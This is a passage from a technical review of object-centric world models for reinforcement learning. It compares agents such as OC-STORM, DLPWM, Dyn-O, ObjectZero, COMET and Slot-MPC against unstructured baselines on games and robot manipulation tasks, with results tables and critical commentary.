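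3. A decoder draws the object and its mask from the object's latent alone. The loss compares the mask with one from a simulator or a segmenter, and compares the drawing only inside the object's outline.

FOCUS's object losses force the shared state to keep information about small objects, but the policy still acts on the shared state. Objects serve mainly as a training signal, so the policy has less object structure to use when choosing actions than it would in SOLD or STICA.

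On six manipulation tasks with frequent rewards, including opening a door and stacking a cube, FOCUS reached a higher mean and median return than Dreamer after 2 million steps. It also did better than a Dreamer agent that received the objects' true positions. Ferraro and colleagues used three seeds per task. FOCUS can also reward the robot for bringing objects into unfamiliar states, which led it to touch and move objects more often than general curiosity methods did. The main weakness of FOCUS is that it scales poorly, because each object needs its own drawing and mask. Ferraro and colleagues consider more than two objects a problem, whereas OC-STORM handled four in several Atari games.

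### Boss fights in Hollow Knight

Hollow Knight suits OC-STORM better than Atari does because a boss fight involves a few distinct characters and the layout of the room matters little. Moving scenery also interferes with models that reconstruct the whole image. The agent sees nine frames per second and can press any combination of eight keys, which gives 256 possible actions. Its 100,000 decisions amount to about three hours of play.

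The agent gets a reward for each hit on the boss, scaled by the damage. When the boss hits the player's character, the fight goes on, but the training data mark that moment as the end of an episode, so the agent learns to deal as much damage as it can before it is next hit. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than the usual penalty for taking damage.

The table shows the mean return and the share of fights won, over three training runs with 20 test fights each.

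| Boss | Return, STORM | Return, OC-STORM | Wins, STORM | Wins, OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 35.0 | 41.7 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Hornet Protector | 28.1 | 32.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Mage Lord | 19.6 | 28.0 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Mantis Lords | 33.2 | 35.2 | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Mawlek | 36.9 | 37.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Pure Vessel | 8.9 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pure Vessel, 400,000 decisions | 25.3 | 35.0 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

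OC-STORM has a higher return than STORM against every boss. Over the six shorter runs, its average win rate is 64%, compared with 52% for STORM. Mage Lord accounts for more than half of that difference. The win rate against Mawlek does not improve because STORM already wins almost every fight.

God Tamer is the exception: OC-STORM deals more damage there but wins less often. An agent can raise its average damage by doing better in fights it still loses. The drop in win rate from 70% to 55% may also be due to chance, because each rate comes from only 60 fights by three trained agents.

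Both agents more than doubled their returns against Pure Vessel, one of the hardest bosses in the game, when training was extended from 100,000 to 400,000 decisions. STORM's return after 400,000 decisions was well above OC-STORM's after 100,000. The object vectors still helped after 400,000 decisions, so in this fight they did more than speed up early training. But OC-STORM won only about 8 of 60 fights, compared with 4 for STORM.

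Object vectors slightly improved performance on Mantis Lords, even though Cutie confuses the identical opponents. They also improved performance on Ms. Pac-Man, despite its maze and identical pellets. Tracking some objects correctly can evidently improve performance even when others are confused.

### Against other Atari agents

OC-STORM's mean of 134.8% is respectable but not a record. The table compares it with other agents that don't search ahead when they act.

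| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 156.6% | 71.3% |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 146% | 37% |
| OC-STORM (2026) | 134.8% | 43.8% |
| EMERALD (2025) | 134% | 51% |
| STORM, as published (2023) | 127% | 58% |
| DreamerV3, as published | 125% | 49% |
| NASDAQ (2026) | 93% | 34% |

The figures for EMERALD and the original STORM come from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced EMERALD. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action directly. All the other agents train a policy in imagination.

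EfficientZero and its successor, EfficientZero V2, search through possible futures before each move and do better still without using objects. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives EfficientZero a mean of 194.3%. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on the benchmark.

Some model-free agents are also strong. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five copies of BBF, a large model-free network. It reports the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest, because easy games such as Krull, Boxing and Breakout inflate the ordinary mean. Those are three of the four games that helped OC-STORM most. The ensemble scored 0.96 and a single BBF network scored 0.84. The closest figure for OC-STORM is 0.72,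 the average of its middle 14 games, which is only roughly comparable because it averages over games instead of runs.

*DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative comparison for OC-STORM because it addresses the same problem without objects. It compares each frame with the previous one and keeps only the pixels that changed, plus a margin around them. A second encoder turns these pixels into an extra latent, which DreamerV3 learns to predict alongside its usual one. Nobody has to outline objects, and comparing frames takes almost no computing time.

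DyMoDreamer improves on the published DreamerV3 by 32 points on the mean and 22 on the median. OC-STORM's object vectors improved the rerun DreamerV3 by 13 points on the mean. The two baselines differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of what an Atari agent needs is help attending to small moving objects. A latent for whatever moved provides that help without distinguishing one object from another, so it does little to make the agent easier to interpret.

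## Good prediction without good control

OC-STORM can find objects only after a person outlines some of them. DLPWM finds them without labels and represents them as particles, which are easier to interpret than slots. Ferraro and colleagues built it hoping this representation would help a policy handle new combinations of shape and colour. DLPWM reconstructed images about as well as DreamerV3 or better, but the policies trained with it performed worse.

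### Particles that respond to actions

DLPWM extends DDLP, a model that predicts video by moving particles. The particle for object $k$ at time $t$ is a list of five parts:

$$z_t^k = (z_p,\; z_d,\; z_s,\; z_\tau,\; z_f)$$

These are the position in the image, the depth (which determines what covers what), the scale, the transparency and a vector of visual features. A person can read the first four directly but needs a decoder to interpret the features.

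DDLP has no input for actions, so Ferraro and colleagues added one. At each time step, DLPWM does the following:

1. An encoder turns the image into a set of particles.
2. A dynamics predictor takes all particles and actions so far and outputs one hidden vector per particle. A decoder turns each hidden vector into a predicted particle.
3. An aggregator combines the hidden vectors into a single vector, from which a small network predicts the reward.
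4. The actor and the critic, which follow DreamerV3's design, choose and evaluate actions. Each has its own aggregator.

The policy was tried with two kinds of aggregator. One is a graph network in which every particle is a node and an extra node collects information from all of them. The other is a transformer modelled on SOLD's, with one output token and one register token.

### Better images, worse grasps

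Ferraro and colleagues compared DLPWM with DreamerV3 on a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube. They also built the Generalization Arena, where the object can be a cube, a ring or an L-shaped piece in red, blue or green. They trained both world models on seven of the nine combinations and kept the other two for testing.

The table gives LPIPS for predictions that run 15 steps ahead. LPIPS uses a pretrained vision network to measure how different two images look, so lower is better.

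| Scenes | Reconstruction, DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, DLPWM | Prediction, DreamerV3 | Prediction, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Arena, training combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Arena, unseen combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

On unseen combinations, DLPWM's reconstruction error is a third lower than DreamerV3's, but the two predict equally well. Neither model does clearly worse on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. The only error that rises is DLPWM's prediction error, from 0.110 to 0.118, and that increase is within the margin of error. The test was apparently easy for both models, so it doesn't show that particles generalize better.

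The team then trained policies on cube lifting while the world model kept learning. With either aggregator, the policy learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and it earned less reward than DreamerV3. Since the policy struggled at the same stage with both aggregators, the choice between them is probably not the main cause. SOLD also did worse than DreamerV3 at pushing and picking up cubes of a fixed colour.

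Ferraro and colleagues report policy results only for the standard cube, and only as reward curves. They therefore didn't test their original idea that particles would help a policy handle new combinations. The curves show that the more interpretable model performs worse on lifting, but not how much lower its success rate is.

### Latents that shift before contact

The policy did well until the gripper had to touch the cube, so the team examined how the latents change around contact. In ten test episodes, they found 39 moments when the arm first touched the object. They aligned these moments at frame 0 and averaged the changes in the object's position, scale and visual features over the surrounding frames.

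The object's latents started to change up to ten frames before contact at frame 0, when the arm was close but nothing had touched the object. They should have stayed still until then. The proposed explanation is that the nearby arm disturbs the object's particle, so the policy receives a wrong position or size for the object. This error would matter little while the arm is far away, but it appears just as the gripper approaches to grasp the object, which requires precision. The team also suspects that particles sometimes switch objects.

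Image scores can easily miss such a fault. The decoder blends all the particles into one picture, so if the cube's particle starts to represent a few pixels that the arm's particle used to represent, the picture may not change. The scores also average over the whole image, most of which is far from the gripper.

This diagnosis is a hypothesis. The policy results come from two seeds per agent, and the contact analysis shows only that the shift occurs at the stage where the policy struggles. Ferraro and colleagues didn't intervene, for example by giving the policy the cube's true position during the last ten frames to see whether it then lifted the cube. They also didn't report whether episodes with larger shifts failed more often, or whether DreamerV3's latent also shifts near contact without harming its policy.

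They propose a remedy but did not test it. The policy would receive a moving average of each particle alongside the raw particle:

$$\bar z_t = \alpha\,\bar z_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,z_t$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.9, a disturbance lasting one frame would enter the average at a tenth of its size. A constant shift lasting ten frames would reach 65% of its size ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Smoothing would therefore help more against flicker than against a slow drift like the one before contact. Heavier smoothing would reduce the drift more but lag further behind a cube that is actually moving.

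### The same gap in unstructured models

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good control in unstructured models either. Kim explains why with the standard result that two situations can lead to the same predicted images but call for different actions if the reward depends on something the images don't show. Researchers call the general problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict but used to help choose actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) treats reliance on image and video scores as a new case of this mismatch.

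Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measured the mismatch in LeWM, an unstructured model that predicts its own next latent instead of an image. One task was PushT, where a round agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. To measure prediction error in physical terms, they trained a decoder to read physical positions from the latents of real images, froze it and applied it to predicted latents. Then they trained LeWM for five more epochs, with three seeds, and tested each checkpoint with a planner.

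The first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four cut the remaining error by 11%, but success only reached 94.7%. Over the 15 checkpoints from these five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. A ceiling on the task doesn't explain the plateau, because when the block started where training data were sparse, success rose from 80% to 89% in the first epoch and then also stopped improving. On a navigation task called TwoRoom, the error fell by 93% but success didn't measurably change.

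Control can even get worse while prediction improves. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a Dreamer-style model on a lunar landing game. In one run, the planner's smoothed return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the model's validation loss kept falling. Even among runs with the same data and configuration, some collapsed and others did not. None of the 108 measures they computed from the model and recorded data reliably predicted which runs would collapse.

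DLPWM's combination of good images and weak control is therefore not in itself evidence against particles. Such evidence would have to be specific to particles, such as the shift before contact.

### Does slot quality predict planning success?

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether control improves when a model separates objects better. It uses a slot encoder called SlotContrast, which runs slot attention on features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. One of the encoder's losses encourages each object to stay in the same slot over time. The researchers saved the encoder at several stages of training, from poor slots to good ones. For each stage, they trained a world model of the same design on recorded episodes and used the same planner.

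There is no learned policy. The planner receives an image of the goal, encodes it into slots and searches for actions whose predicted slots come closest to it:

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z_k - z_{k,\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_k$ is the predicted value of slot $k$, and $z_{k,\text{goal}}$ is its value in the goal image. If the block is in slot 2 now but in slot 3 in the goal image, the planner compares the block with whatever slot 2 holds in the goal image. Slot quality therefore affects the planner's objective as well as the predictions.

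Two metrics measured slot quality. FG-ARI checks whether pixels of the same object end up in the same slot, ignoring the background. Mean best overlap finds the slot mask that best covers each true object and averages the overlaps. On PushT, the correlation with planning success was 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mean best overlap, though planning success levelled off once the slots were good.

These correlations are high, but they come from successive stages of one encoder's training, so other things probably improved along with the masks, such as how much the slots reveal about the block's angle. A comparison with VideoSAUR, an encoder that splits objects between slots and mixes them with the background, suggests that clean masks matter less than the correlations imply. The table gives success rates on PushT, where random actions succeed 2% of the time. Some versions of the model also received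 measurements of the agent's own state, and some had to predict one hidden slot from the others during training.

| Encoder | Slots only | With a hidden slot | With the agent's state | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 52.0% | 73.3% | 85.3% |

VideoSAUR is only 10 points behind with slots alone, even though its slots barely correspond to objects. It matches SlotContrast's best result when both additions are used, and Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the additions compensate for weak slots. The comparison also means that a good success rate doesn't guarantee readable slots.

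The link was weaker on OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Planning success levelled off early in the sweep. The quality scores average over the whole scene, so they mostly reflect how well the model outlines the large arm and depend little on the small cube. Random actions also succeed 48% of the time, which leaves less room for success rates to differ.

Yoon and colleagues compared four fully trained encoders and found no benefit from better segmentation, but all four already segmented simple scenes fairly well. This fits the levelling off on PushT. Better slots seem to help while the model still confuses objects and to matter little afterwards. Similarly, lower prediction error stopped helping LeWM after one epoch.

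### Planning under visual disturbance

Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the scenes without retraining. On PushT they recoloured the agent, the block, the goal or the background, added a distractor, and changed sizes and shapes. They compared the slot model with LeWM and with DINO-WM, which predicts a grid of features from a frozen DINOv2 network and has no slots.

- When objects changed in appearance, the slot model kept the highest success rates, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount and LeWM collapsed.
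- A new background colour was difficult for all three and worst for LeWM.
- When objects changed shape, all three failed, since a new shape also changes how the block moves when pushed.

On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both stayed close to their normal success rates. LeWM performed fairly well with a recoloured cube or arm, but a new background colour or camera angle reduced its success rate to near the 48% achieved by random actions.

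The slot model and DINO-WM both use frozen features from networks trained on large image collections, while LeWM learned only from the task's own data. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore credit most of the robustness to the pretrained features. Slots may also help on PushT, but the slot model used the newer DINOv3 features, which could explain its lead over DINO-WM. The experiment had no DreamerV3 baseline. Slots also had no obvious advantage on the undisturbed task, where LeWM scored 90% in Cheung and He's tests, although their settings may differ.

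### Dyn-O on Procgen games

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that objects improve prediction in visually complex games. It tests its model on Procgen, a set of 2D games with automatically generated levels. The model computes slots from the features of a pretrained image encoder called Cosmos. Early in training, masks from the segmentation model SAM2 direct each slot to an object. The model then uses the masks less and less often, so it doesn't need SAM2 during play. A sequence model predicts how each slot changes, using the same weights for every slot.

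The models trained on a million steps from 200 levels, then predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 new levels. DreamerV3 also received Cosmos features. A third model kept Dyn-O's dynamics but replaced the slots with 196 image patches. The table shows averages over six games. FVD compares generated videos with real ones, SSIM compares local image structure, and PSNR measures pixel accuracy.

| Model | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
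|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 692.5 | 0.56 | 15.70 |
| Dyn-O with patches | 0.41 | 538.4 | 0.53 | 16.10 |
| Dyn-O with slots | 0.33 | 361.3 | 0.62 | 16.34 |

Dyn-O is best overall on all four measures, and the patch version shows that its sequence model accounts for only part of the gain. Of the 331-point improvement in FVD over DreamerV3, 154 points come with the new dynamics and 177 with the slots. But DreamerV3 does better in Caveflyer on every measure except FVD, and it has higher PSNR in Coinrun and Ninja.

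Wang and colleagues froze Dyn-O's encoder and trained a model-free agent on its slots, with three seeds on each of three games, but did not use the world model. Nazirjonov and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that Dyn-O reports only the quality of its predicted images. The agent scored 7.67 in Bigfish, 19.19 in Starpilot and 8.95 in Coinrun, compared with 0.90, 8.80 and 8.00 for an agent that used raw Cosmos features. The slots thus gave the policy better inputs than the general-purpose features they came from. Part of that gain may come from training the slot encoder on these particular games, since the Cosmos encoder was not trained on them.

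Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on Dyn-O's predicted rollouts, so Dyn-O's lead in prediction doesn't show whether training in its world model would produce a better policy than training in DreamerV3's.

### Particles can support good control

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi et al., 2026) reports good manipulation with particles, but uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Its model, LPWM, is a successor to DDLP, which DLPWM extends. LPWM learns from video and gives every particle its own latent action, a short vector that accounts for how that particle changed between two frames. Given an image of the goal, LPWM generates a sequence that leads there. A small transformer, trained on recorded robot actions, then translates the latent actions into robot commands.

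In PandaPush, a robot arm has to push up to three cubes into the arrangement shown in a goal image. The table gives success rates in per cent. Daniel and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier work.

| Method | Latent | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | unstructured | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Diffuser | unstructured | 36.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| EIT+BC | particles | 89.0 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
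| EC Diffusion Policy | particles | 88.7 | 38.8 | 66.8 |
| EC Diffuser | particles | 94.8 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| LPWM | particles | 92.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 |

With two or three cubes, the methods with unstructured latents almost always fail, and the best method uses particles. Pushing involves constant contact, so precise manipulation is evidently possible with particles. But success with three cubes ranges from 14% to 89% among the particle methods, which suggests that the policy that uses the particles matters a lot. LPWM was also at a disadvantage because one model handled all three tasks, while the other methods trained a separate policy for each.

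Results were more uneven on OGBench-Scene, where the robot has to operate drawers, buttons and other objects in the right order. LPWM succeeded in 100% and 89% of attempts on two of the five tasks but in at most 6% on the other three. It averaged 40%, compared with 49% for HIQL, an offline reinforcement learning method.

These results don't settle what went wrong in DLPWM. LPWM's policy learned from recordings in which a robot was already handling the objects, while DLPWM's had to discover grasping by trial and error. On PandaPush, LPWM also had two camera views, which help when the gripper hides a cube. Each LPWM particle stays near the image patch where it started, so the model doesn't need to track particles over time, but a particle doesn't follow an object across the whole scene. Daniel and colleagues did not compare LPWM with DreamerV3, and they left to future work the reward prediction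 that reinforcement learning in imagination would need.

### Strong agents with weak world models

Good control can also occur without good prediction. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examines five agents without object latents, including DreamerV3 and STORM, the basis of OC-STORM. The researchers froze each trained agent's world model and trained a policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own learning method. They then tested that policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

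| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong, every new policy did far worse than the original. When an outside policy played inside the frozen models, the ball vanished or reversed in mid-air, and in STORM the paddle sometimes failed to respond to actions. The study used one training run per agent, but for each of the four agents tested, the new policies scored lower in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari100k games.

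A possible explanation is that the world model only has to be accurate near the current policy's behavior, because the agent collects new experience and corrects the model when the policy changes. To test this, the researchers froze the world models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend. Constant correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

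DLPWM's world model also kept learning alongside its policy, so imperfect imagined sequences would not necessarily have stopped the policy from lifting the cube. A faulty encoder is harder to work around because the policy depends on it both in imagination and in the real environment.

The Pong researchers also tried to repair the models by adding a loss for the ball alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p-\hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1,\sum_p m_p\big)}$$

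The mask $m_p$ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere, and $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the real and predicted pixel values. Dividing by the ball's area keeps a small ball from making the loss small. The masks come from SAM2 and are used only in training, so the latent stays unstructured.

With this loss, new policies trained on images from frozen models scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five architectures. The score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 with DreamerV3 and from −9.6 to −1.0 with DIAMOND. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the loss weight using the same kind of test. STORM stayed at −21, probably because its main fault was responding poorly to actions, which a sharper ball doesn't fix.

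## Planning with slots

Most of the world-model agents described so far train a policy in imagination and then act without using the model. A planning agent relies on its model's predictions every time it acts, so a badly predicted slot can directly cause a bad action. One slot planner shares most of its design with a strong unstructured planner, which allows an unusually close comparison between the two.

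### Exchanging the parts of EfficientZero V2

In January 2026, Vakhitov and colleagues introduced ObjectZero, which they built from the code of EfficientZero V2. EfficientZero V2 has an unstructured latent and chooses actions by tree search:

1. The agent picks a set of candidate actions for the current state.
2. The dynamics model predicts the state that follows each candidate, and the search continues from there with further actions.
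3. The reward and value models estimate how much reward each path will bring. The search drops weak candidates in rounds and spends its remaining simulations on the better ones.
4. The policy learns to imitate the result of the search, and the value model learns from the average return of the simulated paths. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the value model learns from real rewards instead.

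ObjectZero keeps this procedure and replaces the networks inside it.

| Component | EfficientZero V2 | ObjectZero |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | convolutional, learns with the agent | SLATE or DINOSAUR, pretrained and frozen |
| Dynamics model | convolutional | graph network |
| Reward, value and policy models | convolutional, then an MLP | graph network, then an MLP |
| Loss on the predicted next state | cosine similarity | squared error |

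DINOSAUR is a slot encoder that learns by reconstructing the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels, which suits more realistic images. The graph network predicts the next value of slot $i$ from the slot itself, the action $a_t$ and messages from all the other slots:

$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} = \mathrm{node}\Big(s^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big)$$

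The edge network computes one message for each pair of slots, such as those for the finger and a cube. The node network adds up each slot's messages and updates the slot, so the order of the slots makes no difference.

Vakhitov and colleagues kept EfficientZero V2's settings except for a tighter limit on gradient size and, on one task, a different learning rate. The two systems still differ in more than the division into objects. The reward, value and policy losses help train EfficientZero V2's encoder, while ObjectZero's encoder can't adapt to the task.

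### Parity with the stronger baseline

The two agents performed about equally well on both test tasks. On Object Reaching, where a robot finger has to touch the right cube, ObjectZero learned faster than DreamerV3 and every other agent tested except EfficientZero V2. On Block Lifting, where a robot arm has to raise a cube above a certain height, ObjectZero did slightly better than DreamerV3 and nearly as well as EfficientZero V2. Vakhitov and colleagues report these results as learning curves over three seeds, without a table of final scores, so small differences mean little.

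On the reaching task, ObjectZero learns faster than DreamerV3 but about as fast as EfficientZero V2, which doesn't use slots. Its lead over DreamerV3 therefore more likely comes from what it shares with EfficientZero V2, such as the tree search and the way both planners estimate values, than from slots. This puts the interpretability tax in score at about zero on these tasks. A comparison with DreamerV3 alone would have made the tax negative and suggested that slots speed up learning.

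The same doubt applies to other slot agents that beat DreamerV3 but differ from it in many ways. STICA, for example, has a different policy network and a different world model, and Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test it against EfficientZero V2. The doubt applies less to OC-STORM's gains because Zhang and colleagues added object vectors to existing agents and changed nothing else.

Parity on these two tasks doesn't rule out an advantage for slots on others. Neither task is relational, and Yoon and colleagues had already found no advantage for slots on Object Goal, the 2D counterpart of Object Reaching. The odd-one-out tasks would be a better test, but the ObjectZero experiments don't include any.

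ObjectZero also needed data that EfficientZero V2 did not. Its encoder learned from 1 million images for reaching and 300,000 for lifting, all collected by a random policy.

### ROCA's mixed record against DreamerV3

One of ObjectZero's rivals was ROCA, the slot agent that Ugadiarov and colleagues had introduced in 2023. ROCA doesn't search a tree. Its critic uses a world model to look one step ahead:

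$$Q(a) = r(a) + \gamma\,V(z')$$

Here $r(a)$ is the model's predicted reward for action $a$, $z'$ is the predicted next slots, and $V$ estimates the reward that will follow from them. Graph networks compute all three, and the actor learns to choose actions with a high $Q$.

ROCA's main unstructured world-model baseline was DreamerV3, and which of the two did better depended on the task. In a small grid game where the agent moves four objects to a target, DreamerV3 learned slightly faster but ROCA reached a higher return. The two performed similarly when the agent had to push one object with another. In a larger grid with seven movable objects, ROCA was the only agent with a positive return, although it delivered only five of the seven. DreamerV3 learned faster when a simulated robot had to push a cube. Ugadiarov and colleagues attribute ROCA's slower learning on this task to poor slots, which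 scored about 65 for agreement with the true object outlines, compared with more than 90 in the grid games.

They also checked whether ROCA's pretrained encoder gave it an unfair advantage. They took the encoder from a DreamerV3 agent that had already solved the task and gave it to a new DreamerV3 agent, which learned no faster. Starting with the whole trained world model helped a great deal.

ROCA's ablation suggests that its world model and its object structure work best together. Adding a world model to the critic sped up learning when graph networks processed the slots, but not when the agent averaged the slots into one vector.

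DreamerV3's training ratio, which controls how much it trains per environment step, also differs between these papers. Ugadiarov and colleagues set it to 512 because they found that more frequent training improved sample efficiency. The ObjectZero experiments used a ratio of 128, so DreamerV3 might have learned reaching faster in them with the higher setting.

### COMET, a tree search with relevance scores

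In June 2026, Vakhitov and colleagues followed ObjectZero with COMET. It extends UniZero, an unstructured planner whose transformer predicts the next state, and adds STICA's relevance scores to the policy and value networks.

The main difficulty was how to feed the action to the transformer. UniZero uses one action token and predicts the whole next state from the output. With slots, this would force information about every object through a single vector, and versions of COMET that did this performed poorly. COMET instead joins the action to each slot separately, giving each object its own action token, and predicts the object's next slot from that token. The token for a cube out of reach can then carry different information from the token for the gripper.

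COMET runs 50 simulations per search and trains the policy towards a distribution based on how often the search tried each action:

$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

$N(a)$ is the number of visits to action $a$, and the temperature $T$ is 0.25. If three actions receive 25, 15 and 10 visits, their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, but the policy's targets are about 87%, 11% and 2%. The policy therefore learns to strongly prefer the action the search visited most.

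Five of the eight test tasks came from Yoon and colleagues. The others were Block Lifting, Cube Pushing with a robot arm, and Defend the Line, a first-person shooting game. Most runs lasted 500,000 steps, with 1 million for the shooting game and 2 million for Object Interaction. The baselines were UniZero, the PPO agent with frozen slots, and OCDreamer, a version of Dreamer with slots and graph networks. SOLD was a baseline on the three robot tasks only, because it can't handle discrete actions.

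| Tasks | COMET's result |
|---|---|
| Object Comparison, Property Comparison | learns faster and ends higher than all rivals |
| Object Goal | better than its rivals |
| Object Interaction, Defend the Line | about level with its rivals |
| Block Lifting, Cube Pushing | moderate, behind OCDreamer |

Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that COMET falls behind on the last two tasks because its encoder sometimes puts the cube and the background in the same slot. OCDreamer seems less affected by such errors.

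COMET has a higher average score than its rivals early in training. The average divides each score by the best result on that task and gives all eight tasks equal weight, so it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. An agent that led by 40 points on the two comparison tasks and tied on the other six would lead by 10 points on average.

COMET improves on UniZero, mainly on relational tasks. Its experiments don't include EfficientZero V2 or DreamerV3, although two of the tasks are the same as in January, so they don't show whether COMET improves on the parity that ObjectZero reached. OCDreamer's results on lifting and pushing show that tree search isn't always the best way to use slots.

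The slots themselves become unreliable when objects get close to each other. In Object Interaction, COMET predicted the slots well until the objects came close together late in an episode. At that point, the slots the encoder extracted from real images also stopped matching the earlier ones. DLPWM's particles had a similar problem just before the gripper touched the cube.

The relevance scores aren't a reliable guide to COMET's decisions either. In Property Comparison, the value network's scores don't identify the agent and the target, even though COMET learns the task well. In the shooting game, a piece of background gets a high score.

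### Slot-MPC, planning towards a picture of the goal

ObjectZero and COMET learn by acting and collecting rewards. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that learns from fixed recordings without rewards and receives an image of the finished task as its goal.

Slot-MPC trains three networks in advance. A SAVi encoder with four slots and a transformer that predicts future slots both learn from 9,000 recordings of random movement per task. A policy then learns to copy an expert's actions (behaviour cloning) from 200 demonstrations on each of the simpler tasks and 1,800 on each of the harder ones.

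At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image into slots.
2. The cloned policy and the world model together generate a sequence of 8 or 15 actions and the slots expected at the end.
3. The planner pairs each predicted slot with a goal slot so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. This keeps it from comparing a cube with the gripper.
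4. It adjusts the actions to reduce that distance, $\mathcal J$, by gradient descent: $\mathbf a \leftarrow \mathbf a - \eta\nabla \mathcal J$. It makes three such adjustments, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.001.
5. It carries out only the first action and plans again from the next image.

The unstructured planner in the comparison is *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which divides each image into 196 patches and uses the frozen vision network DINOv2 to compute 384 features for each patch. A transformer predicts the patches' future features. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal image, and samples again around them.

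The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 episodes. The first two tasks are from Meta-World. In Stack, the robot must put one block on another, and in Square it must place a square nut on a peg.

| Method | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning with a goal image | 54 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
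| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interpretability tax relative to DreamerV3 is 0 on Button Press, 4 points on Lever Pull, −12 points on Stack and −22 points on Square. With 50 episodes, only the difference on Square is clearly larger than expected by chance.

DreamerV3 also learned under different conditions from the other three methods, which used fixed datasets without rewards. It trained in the environment for 1 million steps on the Meta-World tasks and 5 million on the other two, with rewards but without demonstrations or a goal image. On Square, where a robot has to find a long sequence of precise movements, expert demonstrations may help more than any choice of latent.

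### What planning and slots each contribute

The ablation in Spieler and colleagues shows that planning adds little to the cloned policy.

| Version of Slot-MPC | Button Press | Lever Pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Cloned policy alone, without planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Planning without the cloned policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
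| Sampling instead of gradient descent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Planning makes no difference on the Meta-World tasks. It adds 6 points on Stack and 4 on Square, or three and two more successes in 50 attempts. Slots add more, 22 points on Stack and 18 on Square. But as in SOLD's ablation, the version without slots has only one vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of objects.

The sampling planner performs far worse than the cloned policy it starts from. Spieler and colleagues suspect that it tries actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the model's predictions are unreliable, while gradient descent stays close to the policy. But Zhou and colleagues found that sampling worked better than gradient descent with DINO-WM. They also note that DINO-WM needs recordings covering a wide range of states and actions, which random movement near a lever may not supply.

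DINO-WM's scores of zero are weak evidence against unstructured latents, because DINO-WM plans by sampling and has no cloned policy, and Slot-MPC also fails almost completely when it plans by sampling. Spieler and colleagues suggest that unstructured latents need recordings with much wider coverage, but their single-vector version reached 62% and 48% on the Meta-World tasks with the same data.

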